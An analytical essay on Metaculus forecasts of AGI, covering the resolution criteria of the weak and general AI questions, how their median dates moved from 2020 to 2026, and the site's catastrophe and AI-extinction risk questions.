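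Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, to discourage copying and to keep the first few forecasts from anchoring later ones. In 2023 the hidden period lasted two or three days by default, though it could last weeks in a tournament. Under the old prize rules, some tournaments counted the hidden period as half or even all of the time for which people got credit. Metaculus can also calculate a "spot" score, which uses only the forecast a person had standing when the community prediction was revealed. This is probably the site's cleanest measure of independent judgement, and it doesn't penalise people for not updating their forecasts afterwards.

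After the hidden period ends, users can change a setting to keep the community prediction out of sight, but this is optional. On a question that stays open for years, nearly everyone arrives after the prediction has appeared, so hiding it for the first few days does little to make their forecasts independent.

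## Turning "artificial general intelligence" into a question with an answer

Metaculus cannot score a forecast until someone decides how the question turned out. This is easy for an election but harder for AGI, because two well-informed people can watch the same AI system and disagree about whether it qualifies. Question writers therefore have to include resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine the answer. Forecasters are supposed to predict when a system will meet those conditions, even if they define AGI differently.

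Aguirre now considers this the most valuable part of forecasting. He told Filan that once people have agreed exactly what X is, almost nobody cares whether X is 70% or 80% likely. Reaching that agreement is useful because they have to work out which decision they face and what they need to know to make it. He made an exception for AGI, where he thought a date of 2030 rather than 2035 matters quite a lot to people working on AI safety. But a question's wording can shift the forecast by that much. In autumn 2025, the crowd's dates for the site's two best-known AGI questions were more than five years apart.

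### The two questions

Metaculus credits the weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), only to "Anthony", who is almost certainly Aguirre. It opened on 18 January 2020. Its introduction cites an expert survey in which the middle half of the probability ran from 2040 to well past 2100, and invites users to narrow that range. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 23 August.

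Each question has four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them.

| | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd sentences, using a set on which people also score at least 90% | 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
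| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, using only images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt |
| Physical or simulated world | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

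In a Turing test, judges talk to a computer and to people and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the computer. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) describes its four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, whereas Barnett required only that some humans could do his tasks.

Both authors also required the system to be "unified", which rules out four specialised programs behind one chat window. The system should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the car.

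A developer can resolve either question by demonstrating the system or by making a confident, credible statement that it meets the criteria. If people dispute a claim about the weak question, its author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. A similar committee can resolve the general question by majority vote even without a demonstration, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Barnett's question on a play-money prediction market. Neither question had resolved by 26 October 2026, when Metaculus listed median dates of September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for general AI.

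### Three tests that AI has more or less passed

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria for weak AGI as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with passing the Winograd sentences, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. His count reads the criteria generously, though it is reasonable as a judgement of what AI can do.

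A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that a reader can only interpret by understanding the situation. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" were "small", "it" would be the suitcase. In 2020, GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original sentences and 78% on WinoGrande, the larger and harder set named in the question. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in March 2023. Google's PaLM 2 scored just over 90% that May, so AI passed this test about three years later than Mollick's list implies.

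The SAT result is clearer. The question puts the 75th percentile at a score of 600 in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in March 2023. But the older text of the question also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Large language models are trained on huge amounts of public text, including many SAT papers, and their developers rarely publish a full list of the training data. Read strictly, that clause could have disqualified every leading model, however good at mathematics. Metaculus appears to have dropped it since, because a later quotation of the criteria ends with the images of the exam pages and doesn't include the limit.

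The Turing test is the most doubtful of the three. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, founded an annual chatbot contest in 1990 and offered a silver medal for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. Nobody had won the medal when the contest ended after 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) drew five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous".

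The weak question can still resolve without the contest, since it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. But there are no longer any Loebner judges to say what that type is, so Metaculus administrators tried to work it out from transcripts of past contests. The judges had asked chatbots Winograd-style questions, and the administrators concluded from this that the test had to be adversarial, with "reasonably well informed" judges.

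GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The judges were students and paid online volunteers, few of whom would have known how best to catch out a language model. I doubt that this result satisfies the administrators' reading of the question, though it would not be absurd to rule that it does.

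Asking how to make a chemical weapon is also an easy way to expose most commercial chatbots. A person will probably say they have no idea, or make a joke, while the chatbot will probably give a polite lecture about safety. Developers could train this behavior away, but they would have to want a product that passes itself off as human, and the question resolves only if someone builds and tests such a system.

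For these reasons, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, called this the hardest of the four criteria, since it is the only one with an opponent. The 791 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* disagreed widely. Their median forecast was 60%, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 40% to 75%.

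### The Atari test

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game about exploring an underground temple. It became notorious in AI research because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A program that learns by trial and error, repeating whatever earned points, has almost nothing to learn from at first. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program mastered dozens of games but scored zero on this one.

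Later programs learned to play Montezuma's Revenge well, but slowly. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games in 2020, after training on billions of frames. The weak question's limit of 100 hours of play is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second, so the question mostly tests how quickly a system learns.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, describes the weak question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, because GPT-3 and Agent57 had both shown surprising generality. But GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games and Agent57 couldn't do an SAT paper, and the "unified" rule excludes combining two separate programs. Operator had trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

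Models have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without written instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning available between moves. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it could learn a simple game in much less than 100 hours. It isn't conclusive, because ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires the player to react in real time.

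Nobody seems to have published an attempt under the question's conditions. AI developers stopped competing over Atari games years ago, and passing this test would bring little publicity to a company that can advertise new mathematical results. The game gets little attention even on Metaculus, where *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a 30-minute limit, had only 61 forecasters by August 2025. More than 1,500 people had answered the weak AGI question by then.

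Suppose that someone does run the test, and a language model explores all 24 rooms in 40 hours. The author and his two experts might still have to settle several arguments:

- The model has probably read guides to the game. The criteria allow learning from "just visual inputs and standard controls", but it isn't clear whether that excludes what the model already knew.
- The model might write a small program, train it to play, and let it take over the controls. That could count as one resourceful system or as two systems stuck together.
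- The model might need outside software to store notes. On ARC-AGI-3 a change in such software made the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%.

The same people would also have to choose a date. The question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described the system "and its capabilities", which can be earlier than the day anyone agreed that it qualified. If a hobbyist showed in 2028 that GPT-6 Astra could do everything on the list, the answer might be September 2026, when OpenAI released the model, or 2028, when the public first learned that it could play the game. In the October 2026 listing, the crowd put a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of that may come from old forecasts that users hadn't updated, but it also makes sense for a forecaster who expects a backdated resolution to give past dates some weight.

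### A model Ferrari and a two-hour conversation

AI has got less far with the general question, though two of its tests are on paper and look easy for a 2026 model.

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's o1 averaged over 90% in September 2024. Barnett's question originally also required at least 75% in every subject. Outsiders often couldn't check this, because developers usually publish only the average. Some of the official answers are also wrong. For one question, the original source gives B and MMLU gives C, so a system that answers correctly loses the mark. A separate Metaculus question on the same exam, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was still open in July 2025.

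On APPS, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test case, and the system gets one attempt per problem. The best models in the 2021 paper that introduced APPS solved less than 1% of the interview-level problems. Models that can now finish a day's work for a software engineer can very probably solve 90% of them, but developers have moved on to harder tests and have little reason to report an APPS score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) highlights programming and computer-use results for GPT-6 Astra only from newer benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 57.9%.

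The Turing test lasts two hours, compared with five minutes for the Loebner test, and judges can send pictures and recordings. It has all the difficulties of the Loebner test, and the extra time gives judges more chance to expose a machine. One success is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed, but no developer seems to have announced one.

The model car is probably the largest obstacle. The AI can use any suitable robot body, but it has to assemble a detailed scale model by itself, following a guide written for hobbyists. It must pick up small parts, fit them the right way round, notice mistakes and keep track of a long job. AI systems may lack this ability, and no public demonstration has come close enough for anyone to press for a resolution. Without the car requirement, the general question might be open for the same reason as the weak one, which is that nobody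 has bothered to run the tests.

### Changing the criteria after people have answered

The general question opened in August 2020, but its criteria include a programming benchmark from May 2021 and a "circa-2021" model car, so someone must have rewritten them after forecasting began. The earliest forecasts were therefore based on different wording, and a graph that joins them to later ones reflects that change as well as changes of opinion.

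Metaculus later changed the wording again. In the February 2026 copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the 75% minimum for each MMLU subject is gone and only the 90% average remains. The errors in the exam may be the reason. The change is sensible, since a faulty answer key in one subject shouldn't delay the question's resolution. It also makes the criteria slightly easier to meet, which gives forecasters a reason to move their dates earlier without any news about AI.

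The weak question no longer has its original name or its limit on SAT papers. An earlier version used the four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", and people quoted its date as a forecast of when AGI would arrive. The current title uses "weakly general AI", which is a better description, though people still shorten it to "AGI".

Leaving a flawed question unchanged also causes problems. If Metaculus had kept the SAT clause, the date might have depended on whether a company disclosed its training data, which nobody uses the forecast to learn about. An edit fixes the question for future forecasters but disadvantages those who answered the old version and don't come back. Marking each change on the graph would help readers more than refusing to edit.

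### Too easy, or too obscure

Many people think the criteria are too easy. None of the paper tests takes more than a few hours, and a system might pass all of them and still be unable to run a project for a month, recover from its own mistakes or learn an unfamiliar job. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* imagines a model that passes Barnett's tests but can't develop new abilities on its own. It suggests asking instead whether anything fundamental prevents the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but only seven of them took part, betting small amounts of play money, so the figure is very poor evidence.

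Others complain that the criteria are too obscure. A system could transform the economy without resolving the weak question if it failed at the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, or the general question if it couldn't assemble a toy car. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on no "because of" Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but the price then reflects opinions about the game as well as about intelligence.

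Both complaints can be right, because a test's difficulty doesn't determine its relevance. A test that is too easy to establish general intelligence can still delay the question's resolution for years if nobody runs it.

Requiring a system to pass every test makes the delay worse. If four independent tests each have an 80% chance of a published pass by some date, the chance of a pass on all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a different kind of rule, under which success on eight of ten varied tasks would be strong evidence of generality. With the same 80% per task, the chance of at least eight passes is 68%. Real tests aren't independent, since a better model tends to improve on all of them, but under the Marcus–Brundage rule one neglected or badly designed task can't prevent a system from qualifying.

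A third objection is that forecasters may not be answering the question as written. Someone who sees "general AI system" in the title may enter the date when they expect AGI in their own sense. In a copy of the general question from February 2026, users had listed factors that might change the date, including a war over Taiwan, regulation, a collapse in funding and someone solving the alignment problem. Progress on model cars or Turing tests wasn't among the factors at the top of the list. This is weak evidence, because a war over Taiwan would also delay progress on the written criteria. But if many forecasters do go by the title, the date combines answers to at least two different questions, and improving the criteria won't separate them.

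The best defence of Metaculus is that any criterion a stranger can check has to be narrower than the idea behind it. A stranger can check a score, a conversation or a finished car, but can't directly observe whether a system "matches people across a wide range of tasks". Requiring four very different abilities from one system also tests generality better than requiring any one of them alone, provided that nobody built the system just to pass the tests. I think this justifies narrow criteria, but not the choice of a test with no organiser, such as the Loebner Prize, or one that developers had no lasting reason to run.

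An alternative is to let experts decide, as in the Manifold question on weak AGI by the end of 2025, which would resolve yes if "industry experts" agreed that AI had got there. One interested trader refused to bet on the grounds that such experts are biased. That objection looks stronger since September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that personally he thought "we're there". Both have a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model. AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

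A confident, credible statement from a developer can resolve either Metaculus question, but the developer has to state that the system meets the written criteria. Brockman said in his interview only that GPT-6 Astra feels like AGI, and both questions were still open a month later. If the criteria had been worded more loosely, his remark might have resolved them.

### One system, two answers

Different definitions of AGI give different answers even for existing systems. Brockman considered GPT-6 Astra to be AGI. It nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous software, but ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, warns against treating a full score as proof of AGI. Some researchers in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributed the model's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. GPT-6 Astra has not resolved either question on Metaculus.

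It can even be unclear which system people are judging. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and checked it. AGI Society pointed out that abilities spread across several models don't necessarily belong to any one of them. If the proof survives outside scrutiny, it would count towards what OpenAI can do with all its models, but under the "unified" rule it doesn't count towards GPT-6 Astra.

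A hypothetical AI system could do any job a person can do at a computer, for months at a time, as well as a good employee, but be unable to control a robot and always admit to being an AI. It would count as AGI if AGI means the ability to automate all office work, and it might put hundreds of millions of people out of work. But it would fail two of the four tests in Barnett's question, the car and the conversation.

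A different system might build the model Ferrari, fool the judges for two hours and pass both written tests, but lose track of any task that lasts longer than a day. Barnett's question would resolve even though the system couldn't replace an accountant. Despite the two questions' names, neither set of criteria contains the other, so the weak question could stay open after the general one had closed if nobody had tested the system on Montezuma's Revenge.

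Barnett has since written another question, based on a long Turing test, and called it a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than an earlier one. But each new question starts without a history of forecasts. The two older ones each have years of forecasts from more than 1,800 people, which is a major reason people keep quoting them.

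## How the forecast date for general AI has moved since 2020

On 22 February 2025, the median forecast on the general AI question was 4 April 2030. It then moved to a latest date of November 2033 before moving earlier again, and on 6 December 2026 it was 15 April 2030.

The table gives the medians for both questions. Where figures exist, the brackets show the range of dates that holds the middle half of the crowd's probability.

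| Date of forecast | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| November 2020 | 2032 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | about 2033 |
| December 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 (Sep 2025–Oct 2029) | 1 Jan 2032 (Jul 2027–Apr 2043) |
| February 2025 | – | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) |
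| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025–May 2030) | 2033 |
| October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) |
| January 2026 | – | Nov 2033 |
| March 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) |
| October 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) |
| December 2026 | – | 15 Apr 2030 |

Three of the early dates for the question about weak general AI come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In March 2023, Leong put general AI about ten years away in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Most of the figures from December 2024 onward are Metaculus's own, and Longterm Wiki preserved those for March 2026.

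### The fall in 2022

The weak question's date fell from 2050 to 2032 within the first year, gradually rose to 2042, and then fell sharply during 2022, though people often describe it as having dropped steadily since 2020. The 2050 figure is hardly comparable with the later ones because only about 20 people had answered by then, compared with 747 by the time of The Decoder's article.

Scott Alexander suggested that three announcements in the spring of 2022 triggered the sharp shift to earlier dates: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a large Google language model; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how much data a model of a given size needs. Gato, a single DeepMind network that could both chat and play Atari games, moved the date earlier again. One forecaster had doubted that anybody would bother to combine those abilities in one system, as the question requires,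 and changed their forecast from 2034 to 2026 when DeepMind did it.

A commenter on Leong's post thought the data was too noisy to date the break to a particular month.

New forecasters may also have caused part of the fall. About 60 joined the weak question within a few days in April 2022, adding roughly a fifth to its total, possibly because they had read blog posts about the falling date. Metaculus gives the newest forecasts the most weight. Under its current formula, if 60 people join a question with 300 forecasters and nobody else updates, the newcomers' forecasts get about 83% of the weight, which could move the published date by years.

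### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Wiblin (2026) gives a fuller explanation of the swings since 2024 in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, though it doesn't fit the Metaculus dates very well. He attributes the shift to earlier forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Metaculus median for general AI did move 21 months earlier between late December and late February.

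According to Wiblin, opinion then shifted toward later dates in the second half of 2025. Companies had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. People had hoped the skill would carry over to messier jobs such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models longer to think, and the world didn't have enough chips to keep increasing thinking time at the same rate. Wiblin says the general AI median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year, but is not very confident in this explanation for the change.

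The timing is a problem for this explanation. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* already gave the median forecast for general AI as 2033 in July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and before most of the gloom that Wiblin describes. Counting from January also understates how far the date moved. Between its low point in February and the following January, it moved later by three years and seven months.

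In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a sequel recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) dated the reversal in mood to December 2025, when programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial projects by itself. AI companies' revenue then grew much faster than expected. Wiblin also withdrew part of the earlier argument about thinking time, because Redwood Research had found that the cost of having an AI do a task stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human. He brought his own dates forward by about a year.

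Metaculus barely followed at first. In June 2026 its date for general AI was still February 2033, nine months earlier than in January, and its date for weak AGI had moved eight months later since the previous October. Between 20 June and 26 October, the general date moved 27 months earlier and the weak date nearly ten. Nobody seems to have published an explanation from the forecasters themselves. By December, users had attached a November blog post to the general question's page as a reason for an earlier date. It argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, looked likely in 2027 after all. The post may have contributed to the latest move, but it came too late to explain the drop between June and October.

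### Did the date really start 50 years away?

Some sources report a much larger fall. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that Metaculus-type estimates have fallen from 50 years to five, even for definitions that include robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the same two numbers and dates the first to 2020, which would put the median at about 2070. It calls the figure a mean in one place and a median in another.

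The five-year figure is correct for the general question in February 2025. The 50-year figure is harder to confirm. It can't come from the weak question, whose median was 30 years away in early 2020 and 12 years away by that November, and the general question didn't exist until 23 August 2020.

The number also appears in a chart by the investment firm ARK Invest (2024), which falls from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8, and marks the launches of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The chart describes the general question's criteria, but it begins in 2019 and the question opened only after GPT-3 came out, so the first points must come from something else. The later points look sound, since 18 years fits a median of 2040 when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. A median near 2070 may therefore be about right for the question's first weeks, but the chart isn't good evidence for it.

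Giving forecasts as "years away" also exaggerates how much opinion has changed, because the number falls by one every year even if nobody changes their forecast. When it fell from 50 years in 2020 to five in 2025, the forecast date moved 40 years, from 2070 to 2030, and the other five years of the drop were time passing.

### What a median date leaves out

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus's general question was 8 November 2030. The crowd gave only a quarter of its probability to the two and a half years before that date, so the median does not mean that AGI is expected in 2030.

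| Period | Length | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 26 March 2028 | 17 months from the forecast | 25% | 18 points |
| 26 March 2028 to 8 November 2030 | 31 months | 25% | 10 points |
| 8 November 2030 to October 2036 | 71 months | 25% | 4 points |
| After October 2036 | no fixed end | 25% | – |

The forecast is right-skewed, with probability concentrated in the early years and a long tail of later ones, so the most likely single year is well before the median. If the crowd is right, someone who plans for general AI to arrive around 2030 has a one in four chance of seeing it within a year and a half, and the same chance of still waiting for it in ten years.

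The median also does not reflect how long the tail is. If the last quarter of the probability were centred on 2040 and forecasters shifted it to 2070, the median would not change, but the average date would move seven and a half years later.

The median can move only a little while the forecasts behind it change a lot. Between December 2024 and October 2026, the median for general AI moved about 14 months earlier. Over the same period, the early end of the range moved eight months later, from July 2027 to March 2028, and the late end moved six and a half years earlier, from April 2043 to October 2036. Forecasters became much more doubtful about very late dates and slightly more doubtful about very early ones.

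### Why the date slips when nothing happens

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) states that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, a basic rule of rational forecasting. Someone who says 60% today but is sure they will say 70% next month already has a reason to say 70%. Probabilities should change as news arrives, but the expected change should always be zero.

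This rule applies to the probability that an event happens by a fixed date, but not to a median date, which can be expected to move later most of the time.

The October 2026 forecast gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving by late March 2028 and a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. Suppose forecasters learn nothing before late March 2028 except whether it has arrived. If it has, the probability of arrival by October 2036 becomes 100%. If it hasn't, the probability becomes 67%, because 50 of the remaining 75 percentage points are for dates before October 2036. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 67%, which is 75% again, so the probability isn't expected to drift.

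Under the 2026 forecast, there is a three in four chance that general AI won't have arrived by March 2028. If it hasn't, the median has to move later, because the early dates have been ruled out and the late ones haven't. If it still hasn't arrived by 8 November 2030, the new median is October 2036, the date that splits the remaining probability in half. A forecaster who was four years from the median in 2026 is then six years from it, even though the only bad news about AI has been that general AI hasn't arrived.

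In February 2025 the crowd's median date for general AI was April 2030, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before 10 October 2026. General AI had not arrived by that date. A forecaster who updated the February curve on that fact alone would have moved the median to April 2034 if the probability between April 2030 and April 2038 was spread evenly, or nearer the beginning of 2033 if it thinned out towards the end, as it probably did. The crowd's actual median in late October 2026 was November 2030, which was seven months later than in February 2025 but two or three years earlier than this update would have given.

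The same calculation explains some of the shift toward later dates in 2025. In December 2024, forecasters on the weak question gave a 25% chance of weak AGI before 10 September 2025. After that date passed, the passage of time alone would have moved the median to somewhere between late 2027 and spring 2028. In late October it stood at 17 October 2027, so the ten-month shift can be explained without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. The general question's median moved more than three years later between February and October 2025. The passage of time accounts for about half of that at most, so those forecasters had become more pessimistic about how soon the criteria would be met.

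Metaculus can backdate a resolution, so a past date can still turn out to be correct. In October 2026, the weak question still had a quarter of its probability on past dates. Removing that quarter, on the assumption that no qualifying system is waiting to be recognised, moves the median from September 2027 to some time in 2028.

### A long run in one direction

A median date tends to move later as time passes without general AI arriving, so the large moves to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 required a lot of news or a lot of new forecasters. Some people concluded that the crowd always updated too late and that one could extrapolate the trend. A commenter on Leong's post calculated that the predicted date had been moving 16 years earlier per year since the start of 2022. At that rate, it would meet the present on October 31, 2023.

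The same commenter warned that the answer depended on the kind of curve fitted, and said the data could also be read as a single steep change in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat stretch. The second reading turned out to be much better. In December 2024, the median forecast date for weak AGI was 11 months later than it had been in 2023.

It can be rational for a forecaster to move in the same direction several times in a row. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the theory that AI progress is fast. News arrives every few months, and it supports the theory two times out of three if the theory is true and one time out of three if it's false. Four supportive pieces of news in a row raise the 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. In hindsight, the forecaster kept being surprised in the same direction, but beforehand there was a 60% chance that the first piece of news would go against the theory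 and lower the 20% to 11%. If the theory is true, a forecaster who learns at the right speed would be expected to move upward repeatedly.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes something similar. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend held, and progress exceeded the forecasts. A forecaster who chooses a midpoint like this has to move further toward the new trend if it holds, and back toward the old one if it returns.

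Slow updating produces the same pattern, and it is a mistake. Someone who reads impressive news, shifts their forecast half as far as the news justifies and waits to see what others do will have to make up the rest later. A crowd forecast is delayed further because users have to return to the site to change their predictions. Metaculus's slow response in the first half of 2026 looks more like slow updating. FutureSearch found that every individual forecaster in its comparison who updated between January and April moved to an earlier date. Yet in June, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI was only nine months earlier than it had been in January, and four months later it had dropped by more than two years.

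That is suggestive, but it is one episode, and the forecasters may have been reacting to news that came after June. The two AGI questions share most of their news and probably many of their forecasters, so they amount to little more than one example and can't settle the matter. A convincing test would need many separate questions on which an outsider could have predicted which way the forecast would move next.

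Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift to earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, crowds and models based on computing power all show it. This agreement makes the shift harder to attribute to a quirk of one website. But it doesn't mean the next move will also be to an earlier date, since a good forecast already takes into account what could be learned from the earlier shift.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

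Metaculus forecasters also estimate how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligence, which usually means an AI that outperforms the best people at almost everything. In October 2026 their median was 28.1 months, with half of the probability between 8.45 and 117 months. A year earlier the median was 32.8 months, with half of the probability between 9.46 and 135 months.

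This range is even more lopsided than the ones for AGI, with the near end 20 months below the median and the far end 89 months above it. It looks more balanced as ratios, since the near end is about a third of the median and the far end about four times the median. The crowd puts a quarter of its probability on a gap of nearly ten years or more, and another quarter on less than eight and a half months, which would leave very little time to prepare after anyone noticed that weak AGI had arrived.

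Adding 28.1 months to the weak AGI median of 3 September 2027 gives early January 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts put superintelligence ten months before the crowd's median for general AI, which requires a system that can pass as human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a model Ferrari.

Some of this comes from adding two medians, which doesn't give the median of the total when the distributions are skewed. Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to take 0, 10 or 36 more months, and the gap is equally likely to be 8, 28 or 117 months, however long weak AGI takes. The two medians add up to 38 months, but the median of the nine possible totals is 44. The extra six months would delay superintelligence to the middle of 2030, still before the general AI date.

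The rest could be because different people answered the two questions. Only 357 people had answered the gap question, against about 1,900 for general AI, and those who expect AI to improve very quickly may be more inclined to answer the gap question. The rest could also be a fair forecast under the written criteria, if nobody with a superintelligence takes the trouble to have it build a toy car.

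## Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

People who work on AI often quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean human extinction while others include lesser disasters, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Metaculus doesn't have one either, but its questions at least specify which outcomes count as a catastrophe.

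### The Ragnarök questions

In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu, who posts on Metaculus as Tamay, began a series of questions named after Ragnarök, the destruction of the world in Norse myth. The first, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), counts a fall from any cause within any five-year period. A fall of that size would now mean more than 800 million deaths, over ten times the toll of the Second World War. In August 2025 the median forecast from 398 forecasters was 35%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 10% and 60%. By October the median was 33%, from 413 forecasters.

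In a second group of questions, forecasters assume that such a catastrophe has happened and judge whether a particular cause was responsible. In a third group, they assume a catastrophe from that cause and judge whether it would reduce the population by 95% or more. Besiroglu calls this near-extinction, though it could leave about 400 million people alive.

| Cause | Chance that it caused the catastrophe | Forecasters | Chance of near-extinction if it did | Forecasters |
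|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 468 | 22% | over 200 |
| Engineered disease | 23% | 220 | 8% | – |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 | 5% | 196 |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 33 | 23.9% | 30 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 | 1% | 188 |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 | – | – |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 175 | – | – |

The 25% for AI comes from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* in June 2026. Some of the other figures are older, including those for engineered disease (January 2025) and nuclear war (June 2025).

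The probabilities for the causes add up to 113%, which is impossible if each catastrophe has one main cause. Different people answered each question at different times, and the site doesn't require their answers to be consistent. Scaling the probabilities down to total 100% would put AI at 22%. The estimates for "other risks" need the most caution, because only 33 people estimated how likely that category was to be the cause and only 30 estimated how deadly it would be.

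Forecasters give AI and nuclear war similar shares of the risk of catastrophe, but they think an AI catastrophe is about four times as likely as a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. A war eventually ends, whereas a hostile AI system might keep pursuing the survivors.

### Multiplying the answers

Multiplying the first two answers gives the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and including the third gives the chance that AI causes near-extinction:

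33% × 25% = 8%

33% × 25% × 22% = 1.8%

The calculation allows for at most one catastrophe in the century. A nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered plague in 2060 could both happen, and then it would be unclear which one to count as the cause.

The 1.8% figure is also unstable. In October 2024 the three answers were 30%, 37% and 68%, according to Tamay's question on near-extinction from AI, and their product was 7.5%. Most of the later fall came from the third answer, which dropped to 45% in December 2024 and 22% by the following August. Only 15 people joined that question between October and December, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 15 of 241 have 41% of the total. The middle half of the December forecasts ran from 13% to 86%, so a few new forecasters on one side could move the median far.

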